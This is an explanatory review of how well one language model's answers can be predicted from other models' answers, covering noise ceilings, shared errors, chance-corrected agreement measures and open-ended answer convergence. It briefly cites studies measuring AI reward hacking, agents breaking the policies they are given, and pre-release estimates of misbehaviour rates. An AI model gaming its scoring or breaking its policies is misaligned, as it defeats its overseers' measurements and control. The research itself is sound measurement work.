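# Predicting a language model's answers from other models' answers, and when this fails

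## Predicting one model's answers from other models' answers

Different large language models often give the same answer to a question, even when that answer is wrong. Someone who has three models' answers can therefore make a decent guess at a fourth model's answer without asking it. Polling means guessing the answer of one model, the target model, from the answers that other models, the reference models, have already given to the same question.

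For some kinds of behaviour, other models' answers predict a model's own very well. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran nine tests of behaviour on twelve model configurations from six laboratories. One test measured, subject by subject, how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. For each model, they averaged the other models' rates in each situation and correlated that average with the model's own rates, so the prediction used none of the model's own answers. The overall correlation was 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. It varied widely between tests, from 0.89 for reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored) to −0.09 for one test of whether models acting as agents break the policies they are given.

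### The response matrix

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. For a yes/no question, the model therefore has a probability distribution over answers, say 80% yes and 20% no, rather than a single answer, and each time someone asks, sampling draws one of the two. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering also has such a distribution, but an outsider can only estimate it by asking many times.

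The response matrix has one row per model and one column per question. Each cell holds either the model's sampled answer or the probabilities it was sampled from. In the invented example below, model D is the target and its last answer is missing.

| | Q1: Is a white lie about a friend's cooking acceptable? | Q2: Is a virus alive? | Q3: Is a hot dog a sandwich? | Q4: Is the sum of two even numbers even? | Q5: Is a white lie about a friend's singing acceptable? |
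|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Model B | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Model C | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Model D (target) | yes | no | no | yes | ? |

The rows show that on the first four questions D gives the same answer as A three times, as B twice and as C once. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, D's correlations with A, B and C are 0.58, 0 and −0.58. Polling depends on these correlations between models across questions. It predicts that D will answer yes to Q5, because A, the closest reference model, answered yes, as did two of the three reference models overall.

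Comparing the columns gives the opposite prediction. Models A, B and C each gave the same answer to Q2 as to Q5 (yes, no, yes), so the two questions have a correlation of 1 across these models. D answered no to Q2, so the prediction for Q5 is no. The anchor-question method relies on this correlation between questions. It uses the target model's answers to a few questions to estimate its answers to many others.

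Three reference models are too few to show that two questions are related, since two columns filled in by coin tosses would match one time in eight, and a question about viruses has no bearing on one about white lies. But the pattern does exist in real data. In *Anchor Points*, Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) recorded the probability that each of 87 combinations of model and prompt gave to the correct class on six language-classification datasets. For many pairs of questions, the probability on one was close to a linear function of the probability on the other. The tables were also highly redundant. Depending on the dataset, two to seven underlying patterns were enough to reconstruct all 87 rows with an average error of 0.1 or less.

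Similar-question lookup needs no other models. It searches D's row for a stored question of similar meaning. Q1 and Q5 are both about white lies, and D answered yes to Q1, so the prediction for Q5 is yes. (Ho compared polling with lookup on yes/no questions about a model's persona.) Vivek and colleagues found that questions of similar meaning are often not the ones whose columns correlate. High-school physics and college physics shared more vocabulary than any other pair of the six exam subjects they compared, but questions from the two often did not correlate most strongly with each other.

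Every model answered yes to Q4, so that question raises raw agreement (the share of questions on which two models give the same answer) without helping anyone tell the models apart. Analysts often remove such questions. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) began with 37 models and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, and ended with 29 models and 428 questions, partly because it removed the questions on which every model had the same score. It counted the remaining blank cells, 0.73% of the total, as incorrect. This does little harm when so few cells are blank, but if many more were blank, it would make two models look alike merely because both had failed to reply.

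Most public records are far less complete. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, examined a community store of results covering 165 models and 36 benchmarks. Only 15% of the model–benchmark pairs had any results, and 59% of the pairs of models shared no benchmark, so their results could not be correlated row by row. The paper's method, which borrows from lookup, compares two models on every pair of questions they answered and gives more weight to pairs that are close in meaning. This measures similarity even between models that never saw the same question.

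### Which answer, whether it is correct, and in what words

"Predicting the answer" can mean predicting which option the target model picks, whether it is correct, or the text it writes. If we predict the option, we can use the answer key to check whether that option is correct. But if we predict only that the model will get a four-option question wrong, it could still pick any of the three wrong options. For the same reason, a matrix that records only whether each answer was correct, like the one from Humanity's Last Exam, can't show whether two models that both failed a question chose the same wrong option.

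Other models' records also help predict whether a model's answers are correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to read a question and a target model's response and estimate the chance that the response is correct. When trained on the records of eight models together, it classified Llama-3.1-8B's responses correctly 82.0% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a version trained on Llama's record alone. *PredictaBoard* (2025) covers a harder task, in which an assessor has to predict success on each question before the target has received it, and so has no response to read.

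Models differ in wording in ways that are easy to detect. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The differences remained detectable after another model had rewritten, translated or summarized the texts. So reference models can predict what the target will answer well but still predict its phrasing poorly.

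Even a single model's wording can vary when its answer does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes asking one Qwen model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, was set to zero so that the software always took the most likely token, but the requests still produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because a server handles more requests together when it is busy, which changes the order in which it adds up rounded numbers. This slightly changes the results, which can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

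### The noise ceiling

Suppose the target answers a question yes 80% of the time and no 20% of the time. Yes is then its modal answer, the one it gives most often. A predictor has to name an answer before the draw. If it names yes it will be right 80% of the time, if it names no 20%, and switching between the two lands somewhere in the middle. No predictor of a single sample can exceed 80% here, however much it has to go on. This limit is the noise ceiling. Over a set of n questions it is the average share of the modal answer,

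ceiling = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₐ pᵢ(a),

where pᵢ(a) is the probability that the target gives answer a to question i.

The ceiling on prediction accuracy is higher than the rate at which the target agrees with itself. If the target gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, two separate draws match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A reference model with the same distribution, sampled once, would therefore predict the target's answer only 68% of the time. If it were sampled often enough to reveal its modal answer, that answer would match the target's 80% of the time. This limit disappears if the aim is to predict the target's modal answer instead of a single draw, but finding the modal answer requires sampling the target several times. In the 80/20 case, the modal answer gets a majority of ten draws about 97% of the time.

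Temperature changes the ceiling on how well a model's answers can be predicted. In the simplest case, where the answer is one token, the software raises each probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. An 80/20 split becomes 67/33 at T = 2 and 94/6 at T = 0.5. A split of 99.9 to 0.1 changes little, and the favoured answer still has 97% at T = 2. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) describes this effect in an experiment on how people and a model interpret sentences with "only" and "even". With 20 samples for each item, the model's ratings stayed highly stable at every temperature from 0 to 2 because nearly all the probability was already on one response.

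In practice, the ceiling varies a lot. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each question of a general-knowledge test ten times and counted the questions that got the same choice at least nine times. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, the share was 79% at temperature 0.3 and 50% at temperature 1. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, it was 98% and 94%. A model can also be consistently wrong, and those errors are as predictable as consistent correct answers. Mixtral, another of the larger models, gave the same wrong choice at least nine times in ten on 29% of the questions.

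Size alone does not raise the limit on prediction accuracy for questions of judgement. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) put each of its scenarios to frontier models five times. All five runs agreed only 43% of the time on prompts about escalating a conflict, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini, while every model was unanimous at least 97% of the time on prompts about acquiring nuclear weapons. The 43% agreement rate implies that a predictor's average accuracy on the escalation prompts can be at most about 84%. If the most common answer had the same probability p on every prompt, all five runs would match with probability at least p⁵, so p could be no more than about 0.84. For the same agreement rate, the average would be lower if p varied between prompts. A predictor that scores 80% on those prompts could therefore improve by at most about four percentage points.

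When predicting a rate, the ceiling is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach with the measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this ceiling by simulating the noise in their measurements. The average of the other models' rates reached a median of 69% of it.

### Unfamiliar and adversarial questions

A question is out of distribution if it is unlike the questions used to fit the predictor, or unlike the data used to train the models. A question can fit one definition and not the other. For example, a tax question may be unlike the trivia questions used to fit a predictor but similar to many examples in every model's training data.

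An adversarial input is one that somebody wrote or selected to make a model behave differently from usual. For example, somebody might write a prompt telling a model to play a villain, or search old logs for conversations in which a model misbehaved and replay them.

On either kind of question, a prediction can fail because the rule is wrong even though the models still agree, or because the models stop agreeing. These failures are easy to confuse. Suppose a rule fitted to the invented table takes a no from C as evidence that D will answer yes, because the two models mostly differed. If an instruction in front of every question then makes all four models answer no, the rule fails even though the models agree completely. If the instruction instead makes A and C refuse to answer while B and D still answer, the models have stopped agreeing, and refitting the rule's weights helps only if the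 same split recurs.

### Who wants such predictions

Evaluators want to predict a model's answers from other models' answers because testing is expensive. On a suite of 18 tasks, Helm and colleagues asked each model one question per task and used other models' stored responses to estimate its full score. Their average error was 0.137, compared with 0.292 when the score on that one question served as the estimate. With eight questions, the plain score was more accurate, with an error of 0.092 against 0.109, though an ensemble of methods beat both at 0.073. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tried the same idea on 27 newly released models, using only results from earlier models and one, five or ten of the new model's own scores. The new model's own scores helped more than adding further old models did.

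Developers want to know how a model will behave before they release it, and the obvious model to predict from is its predecessor. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed real ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased OpenAI model writing the next reply, and used these replies to estimate how often it would misbehave. For GPT-5.4, they compared the estimates with the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model. The replay estimates were closer to the actual rates in 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour, but were no better on average. They did better where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and were closer in 8 of 11 such categories.

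Some researchers test their understanding of a model by predicting what it will do with untried inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to judge strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, properly nested, or failed on both counts, so a model could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 scored at least 99% on strings of this kind. On strings with equal numbers in the wrong order, most models followed one rule or the other, and a few went by the first bracket alone. Nobody could have predicted this split from the models' answers to the familiar strings, because those answers were nearly unanimous. The researchers predicted it fairly well by examining which brackets each model gave weight to internally while processing ordinary strings.

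## How often models agree on questions with fixed answers

Two models can agree on most questions because both are usually right. Suppose one model is right on 90% of a set of four-option questions and another on 80%, and that their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the questions. Both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, and they choose the same wrong option in a third of those cases, which adds about 0.7%. Their raw agreement is therefore about 73%, even though they have no tendency to share errors.

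The two accuracies also set a range for raw agreement. These models agree on at least 70% of the questions, even if they never miss the same one, and on at most 90%, which happens if the weaker model repeats all of the stronger model's wrong answers. Higher accuracy alone raises agreement. By the same arithmetic, two independent models agree 33% of the time if each is right on half the questions, and 81% of the time if each is right on 90%.

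### Agreement when both are wrong

One remedy is to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option on the questions both missed. The rate expected by chance depends on the number of options. Two models that pick at random among the wrong options match one time in three on a four-option question and one time in nine on a ten-option question. On a two-option question they always match, because there is only one wrong option, so researchers instead have to check whether the models miss the same questions.

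Models can easily agree more often than they would by picking blindly. Exam writers include wrong options that catch a common mistake, and two models can choose the same one without having much else in common. Models can also favour a position in the list. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that differences in overall ability didn't explain. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern stayed with the letters rather than the questions. It depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably matters less for agreement between strong models.

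### Correcting for chance

Chance-corrected measures usually take the form

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A kappa of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models would, and a kappa of 1 means they always agree. The value depends heavily on how one calculates the agreement expected from independent models.

Cohen's kappa, the classic version, uses how often each rater gives each label. This works for labels with a fixed meaning, such as "spam" and "not spam", but in a multiple-choice test the letter B means something different on every question. If each of four letters is correct equally often, each model will choose each letter about a quarter of the time, and the expected agreement will be 25% however accurate the models are. The independent models above agree on 73% of questions, so their kappa would be 0.64.

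Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) that allows for accuracy. Its expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × the average of 1/(k − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. This is the calculation that gave 73% above, so the two independent models score 0. If they agreed on 80% of the questions instead, they would score (0.80 − 0.727)/(1 − 0.727) = 0.27.

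CAPA measures observed agreement as the chance that one answer drawn from each model would match. If one model is split 51/49 between two options and another is split 49/51, this chance is about 50%, almost the same as if both were split 51/49, so the difference in their top answers hardly affects the score. A model that divides its probability among several options scores below 1 even against itself, because its draws vary. CAPA also distinguishes between different wrong answers, which an older measure, error consistency, does not.

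CAPA still assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate the pull of the wrong options on each question instead. To assess a pair of models, they collect the wrong answers that all the other models gave to a question and work out how often two of these, drawn at random, match. They average this over the questions to get a match rate h. Their observed agreement is the share of questions on which both models gave the same wrong answer, out of those that at least one of them missed. The expected value is

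h × w₁w₂ / (w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the two models' error rates. For the models with 90% and 80% accuracy, the fraction is 0.02/0.28, or about 7%. With h at one third, the expected value is 2.4%. If other models that miss a question tend to choose the same option, so that h is 0.6, it is 4.3%. A pair that reached 4.3% would look related on the first baseline and ordinary on the second.

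This kappa is better suited to choosing reference models than to judging whether polling works at all. If every model tends to pick the same wrong option, any model's answer helps predict any other's, but the baseline removes that agreement from the score. A kappa near 0 therefore means that a reference model is no closer to the target than other models are, though its answers may still be useful. Some general agreement remains in the score because the formula uses each model's overall error rate. Two models that fail on the same hard questions get a positive kappa even if they have nothing else in common.

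### Results from two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement on a much larger scale, using stored answers from two public leaderboards. The Hugging Face leaderboard covered 349 open models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM leaderboard covered 71 models, many of them proprietary, and 14,042 questions with four options.

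When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on Hugging Face, compared with 13% for blind picking, and 60% of the time on HELM, compared with 33%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the blind-picking rate. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which can also read images, chose the same option on 97% of the questions both missed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87%, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

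They then fitted a regression to the pairs to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to agreement, holding the other features fixed. Its coefficients imply the following rates of agreement when both models are wrong. "Unrelated" models come from different companies and, on Hugging Face, also have different base architectures.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, unrelated | 0.40 | 0.60 |
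| Average accuracy, same company | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Average accuracy, same company and architecture | 0.54 | no architecture data |
| Both one standard deviation above average, unrelated | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Both one standard deviation below average, unrelated | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| One above and one below, unrelated | 0.38 | 0.58 |

On HELM, two models' accuracy predicts how often they agree far better than whether the same company made them. Company and architecture matter more on Hugging Face, perhaps because that leaderboard includes many adaptations of published models, so two models with the same architecture may be adapted from the same model. Models of similar size also agreed slightly more often. Together, these features explained 34% of the variation in agreement between pairs of models on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM.

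### Why more accurate models share more errors

Goel and colleagues also found that models' errors become more alike as their accuracy rises. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group, so that similarities between one developer's models could not explain the result. More accurate models had higher CAPA scores. CAPA adjusts for accuracy, so the arithmetic in the 73% example can't explain this.

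The pattern also appears in much newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better, and measured whether they erred on the same pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. The correlation between a frontier model's errors and a small model's was only 0.07, so a small model's errors would be of little use for predicting which questions a frontier model will miss.

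Accuracy on the test doesn't fully explain why the frontier models' errors are more correlated than the small models' errors. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the three frontier models were right 71% of the time and the small ones 65%, but the error correlations were still 0.60 and 0.29. The frontier models may share views about safety that differ from the human labels, which would count as errors.

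Mistakes in the answer key can explain at least part of the trend. Suppose 2% of the questions have a wrong key and every model gives the true answer to them. These questions make up 5% of the errors of a model marked wrong on 40% of the test, but 40% of the errors of a model marked wrong on 5%. The models all agree on these questions, so measured agreement on errors rises with accuracy even if the more accurate models' real mistakes are no more alike.

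Faulty answer keys explain most of the cases in which nearly every model chose the same wrong option. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of over 12,000 questions, and found 160 questions that all of them missed. On only seven of these did at least 36 models choose the same option, and in six of the seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Across all 160 questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer was spread fairly evenly between 23%, roughly the chance level, and 100%.

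Models also share errors on questions without multiple-choice options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined small models' rough estimates of quantities. The correlation between errors was 0.59 for different models and 0.91 for two answers from the same model. An audit flagged possible mistakes in the answer key for 5.5% of the items, too few to be the main source of the correlation.

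Difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. A strong model's remaining errors fall on harder questions, which may have more tempting wrong options. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty plays a small part. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each pair was for the small models, and the correlation between frontier models barely changed. But the small models' errors were almost unrelated to the frontier models' errors, so they are a poor measure of difficulty for frontier models, which weakens this evidence.

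### Company and architecture

A shared company is a surprisingly weak predictor of shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the average error correlation was 0.42 among frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. In the study of rough estimates, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than other pairs. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than their separate wrong-answer rates would predict. The clearest effect was among models on Hugging Face, where sharing a company added about seven percentage points to agreement when both models were wrong.

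Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggested that switching from the usual transformer architecture to Mamba may not be a big enough change to make models' errors more diverse either.

Tieman and Markou looked for a better sign of shared failure in how the models write. They put 100 open-ended prompts to 38 models 50 times each and compared the responses with a file compressor, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two responses have patterns in common, joining them before compression saves space. With C(x) as the compressed length of response x, and xy as two responses joined together, the distance between them is

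(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

The distance between texts is low when they have much in common and close to 1 when they share almost nothing. The researchers then shuffled the bytes in each response, measured the distances again and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled versions did not predict. This removes differences in how often characters occur and leaves differences in their order.

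They compared this distance with the models' shared failures on ten benchmarks, asking each question five times. Across 703 pairs, models that were further apart tended to share fewer failures. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after adjusting for the models' accuracy and the similarity in meaning of their responses. Average kappa fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the fifth of pairs furthest apart.

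The effect is small, since a correlation of −0.216 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in rank that remains after those adjustments. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but on six of them its interval included zero. The result also depends on the shuffling step. Without it, and adjusting only for accuracy, greater distance went with slightly more shared failure (a correlation of 0.101). So the measure could help choose between reference models when there are no benchmark answers to compare, but I don't expect it to identify a good one reliably.

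### Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) appears to show much higher agreement on errors. The study tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions, and the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For example, when the correct answer was "both" or "none of the above", models tended to choose a concrete option.

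The researchers reported the 87% without a chance rate, which depends on how they calculated the figure. If it is the share of pairs of failing models that gave the same answer, choosing wrong options at random would produce 33%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, the chance rate would be much higher, for example 63% when three models fail. The result is well above either baseline, but it doesn't show that agreement has risen since Kim and colleagues found 60% on HELM.

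Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by raw agreement and found that the groups followed ability more than company. Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro and not with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But raw agreement favours that result, because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Opus was right on 86.9% of the questions, Gemini on 90.5% and Sonnet on 80.3%. If their errors were independent, Opus would agree with Gemini on 79% of the questions and with Sonnet on 71%. A chance-corrected measure would be needed to tell whether Opus's errors are more like Gemini's than Sonnet's.

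### What other models add to the answer key

Anyone with the answer key can predict an accurate model well without using other models, by always predicting the correct answer. On the Colombian questions, this method would predict 90.5% of Gemini's answers and 57.7% of the answers from Command R, the weakest model. Reference models could improve these predictions only on the 29 questions that Gemini missed and the 129 that Command R missed.

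Copying one typical reference model may do no better than using the key. In Kim and colleagues' regressions for HELM, two unrelated models of average accuracy gave the same answer to 69% of all questions, to 60% of those both missed and to 24% of those at least one missed. Together, these rates imply roughly the following for 100 questions:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 59 |
| Same wrong answer | 10 |
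| Different wrong answers | 6 |
| Only one model right | 25 |

Using the reference model's answer as the prediction matches the target's answer on 69 of the 100 questions. Using the answer key instead matches on about 71, which are the 59 that both models got right and half of the 25 that only one got right. Even when the reference model is wrong, the correct answer is a slightly better guess than the reference model's answer, because the target gives the correct answer on about 12 of those questions and the same wrong answer on 10.

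A reference model can predict the target's answers better than the answer key does when the two models are unusually similar. Text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22% of HELM's questions, so the key could predict at most about 78% of either model's answers. Using one model's answers to predict the other's would be right more than 99.8% of the time. The target should also be more likely to choose a wrong option if several reference models chose it than if only one did, since their agreement suggests that models in general tend to pick that option.

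The target's errors also have to be repeatable, and some are. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, without the passages. On three questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

Reference models are more useful when the answer key is unavailable, because their most common answer can substitute for it. The majority answer of the 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the Colombian questions. A predictor that uses the majority answer can score well on an accurate target model mostly by finding the correct answers, without learning anything specific to that model.

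As models improve, their errors become more alike but also fewer. If a target model answers 95% of the questions correctly, using the answer key as the prediction is already right 95% of the time, and predicting every error would add only five percentage points. An overall score can therefore make it hard to see whether the reference models helped, so it is better to report accuracy separately for the questions the target missed. The predictor still has to work on every question, because nobody knows in advance which ones the target will miss.

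## How often models agree on open questions

A question such as "Name a tree" has hundreds of acceptable answers, so correctness alone can't explain why two models both say "oak", as it often can on a multiple-choice test. Agreement on open questions is therefore more direct evidence that models share preferences. It also matters more to a predictor, which has only earlier answers from other models or from the target itself.

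### The One-Word Census

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty laboratories 96 questions of this kind, eight times each. All the questions had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." except one, which was "Pick a word." Each question started a new conversation with no other instructions, at temperature 1. Parikh merged plurals and spelling variants and then counted exact matches, so the results don't depend on anyone's judgement of whether two answers are similar.

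Across 96 categories, the most common answer made up 58% of answers in the median category and at least 80% in 28 categories. When asked for a tree, models said oak 95% of the time. They said hammer 95% of the time for tools and the Sahara 99% of the time for deserts. When models could pick any word, 372 of 816 answers (46%) were "serendipity", and the next most common word, "apple", came up 44 times. Models agreed least about virtues, where honesty was the most common answer at 23%.

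Small or unusual models don't explain the agreement. Among the 87 models from major laboratories, the most common answer had an average share of 64%, about the same as in the whole group. The one-word limit doesn't explain it either, since oak still came first in 95% of replies when Parikh removed the limit. Removing it did change some answers that were names. Picasso was the most common painter in one-word replies, while longer replies usually began with Vincent van Gogh.

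### Common words and human answers

Parikh tested whether models simply choose common words by ranking the answers in each category by how often they occur in large collections of text. The modal answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more frequent than "carrot", but 92% of the 828 vegetable answers were "carrot" and only 4 were "potato". "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 different words that models picked. On average, the modal answer took 63% of the answers in a category, compared with the 12% it would have taken if models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to word frequency.

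People also have favourite examples, but they agree much less than models do. Psychologists have published the examples that US undergraduates named first for various categories, 20 of which are also in the census. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of these 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of model answers and 36% of student answers. Only 31% of students named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of students, but models gave it in 3 of 828 answers.

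The tasks differed slightly, because the students listed as many examples as they could while each model gave one word. Repeated sampling could also make the models look more uniform, since each model answered eight times. But when Parikh gave each model a single vote, the top answer still received 75% of the votes in the 14 categories with full human data, compared with 34% for people. Models and people had the same top answer in only 5 of these categories, so a survey of people would be a poor substitute for reference models.

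### Predicting with the modal answer

A predictor that always guessed the group's most common answer would be right about 63% of the time on average across the census, ranging from 99% for deserts to 23% for virtues. These figures count the target model's own answers as part of the group, but with 105 models this raises them by at most about one percentage point.

Accuracy also depends on which model is being predicted. Guessing the most common answer would be right about 79% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, 65% for GPT-6 Astra, 57% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 27% for Phi-4, the least conventional model in the census.

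Some of these errors are avoidable. Sonnet 5.5 gave an average of only 1.5 different answers in eight tries, so many of its departures from the modal answer are consistent and could be predicted from its earlier answers. Phi-4 gave about five different answers, so its noise ceiling is much lower and it would be hard to predict even with a record of its past answers.

Polling many models and predicting their most common answer is better than copying one model's answer. For gemstones, models said diamond 30% of the time, sapphire 27%, ruby 21% and emerald 14%. Always predicting diamond would be right 30% of the time, but copying an answer drawn at random from the group would be right only about 23%.

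The reference models also need to have been asked the question in the same words. When Parikh asked for "a precious stone" instead of a gemstone, diamond's share rose to 88%. Asking for an unusual answer changes which answers are common, but models still often agree. When 44 models had to name an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

Models that don't give the most common answer tend to give the same second choice. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95% of the inventor answers other than Edison. So if a target model's earlier answers show that it doesn't say ketchup, mustard is a very good guess.

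Stored answers seem to last for at least a few months. Parikh repeated 31 questions with 41 models about three months after the first round, and the modal answer changed for only two questions. One was the gemstone question, where sapphire and diamond were nearly tied.

### Measuring how conventional a model is

Parikh scores each answer by how surprising it would be to someone who had seen only the other models' answers. The surprisal of answer a, in bits, is

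s(a) = −log₂[(c + 1) / (N + V)],

where c is the number of times other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers from other models to the question, and V is the number of different answers from all models, including the one being scored. Each additional bit means that the answer is half as probable. Adding 1 to the count keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer.

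Suppose a model picked "serendipity" seven times and once picked a word that no other model gave. Without this model's eight answers, N is 808 and "serendipity" has a count of 365. There are 122 different words, so the surprisal of "serendipity" is −log₂(366/930), or 1.35 bits. The unique word has a count of 0 and a surprisal of −log₂(1/930), or 9.86 bits. The average over the eight answers is 2.41 bits, so one rare answer greatly affects the score.

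A model's overall score is the average across all its answers. Scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4. The major laboratories' assistants were generally the most conventional, and models tuned lightly or for role-play were the least. Among 25 models that let users turn off reasoning, the average score rose from 1.54 with the default settings to 2.10 with reasoning off. A predictor should therefore use reference answers collected with the same reasoning setting as the target.

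Newer models aren't consistently more conventional. Later releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen tended to have lower surprisal scores than earlier ones. Claude models showed the same trend through Opus 4.5, but Fable 5 scored 1.76 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. Across six major developers, later models tended to have lower surprisal (a correlation of −0.27). But when Parikh compared only models of similar size, the correlation was −0.12, which could easily be chance.

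### The training stage at which agreement appears

Developers first train a base model to continue text. They then train it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), and usually then on preferences or rewards. Parikh tested three open models whose developers had published a version from each stage. In all three, supervised fine-tuning moved the model furthest towards the group's answers. For OLMo 3.1 32B, it cut surprisal from 5.88 bits to 2.44 and raised the share of modal answers from 23% to 54%. The later stages changed these figures only slightly, to 2.15 bits and 57%.

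Part of this change is the model learning to answer questions. To separate that from its preferences, Parikh took about six of the group's leading answers in each category and compared the probabilities that each base model gave them. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and fine-tuning did not raise this share. So the base models mostly had the preference already, and fine-tuning made it show in their sampled answers. A base model's probabilities could therefore be quite informative about an assistant's answers, even though its sampled answers would be a poor guide.

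The OLMo base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the top answer, at 14%, and the later stages reduced it to 2%.

### The dispute over longer responses

Longer responses rarely match word for word, so researchers usually compare their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when, as vectors, they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

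In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 25 models' responses to 100 open-ended requests, with 50 responses per model to each request. The average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight different models on average. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

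These similarities are much higher than those between responses to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this baseline is too low. A blurb for an invented religion and an answer about oxygen in the air have no topic, vocabulary or format in common. Any two sensible responses to the same request would be more alike than that, even if they contained different ideas.

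Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured the similarity of pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.72 when they identified ideas by clustering the embeddings and 0.70 when they had a language model label the texts. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold for convergence, so a score above 0.8 is weak evidence that two responses share an idea.

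In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some of the effect remains. But the 61% comes from repeated responses by the same model, so it is mainly evidence that models repeat themselves, and much weaker evidence that one model's response predicts another's.

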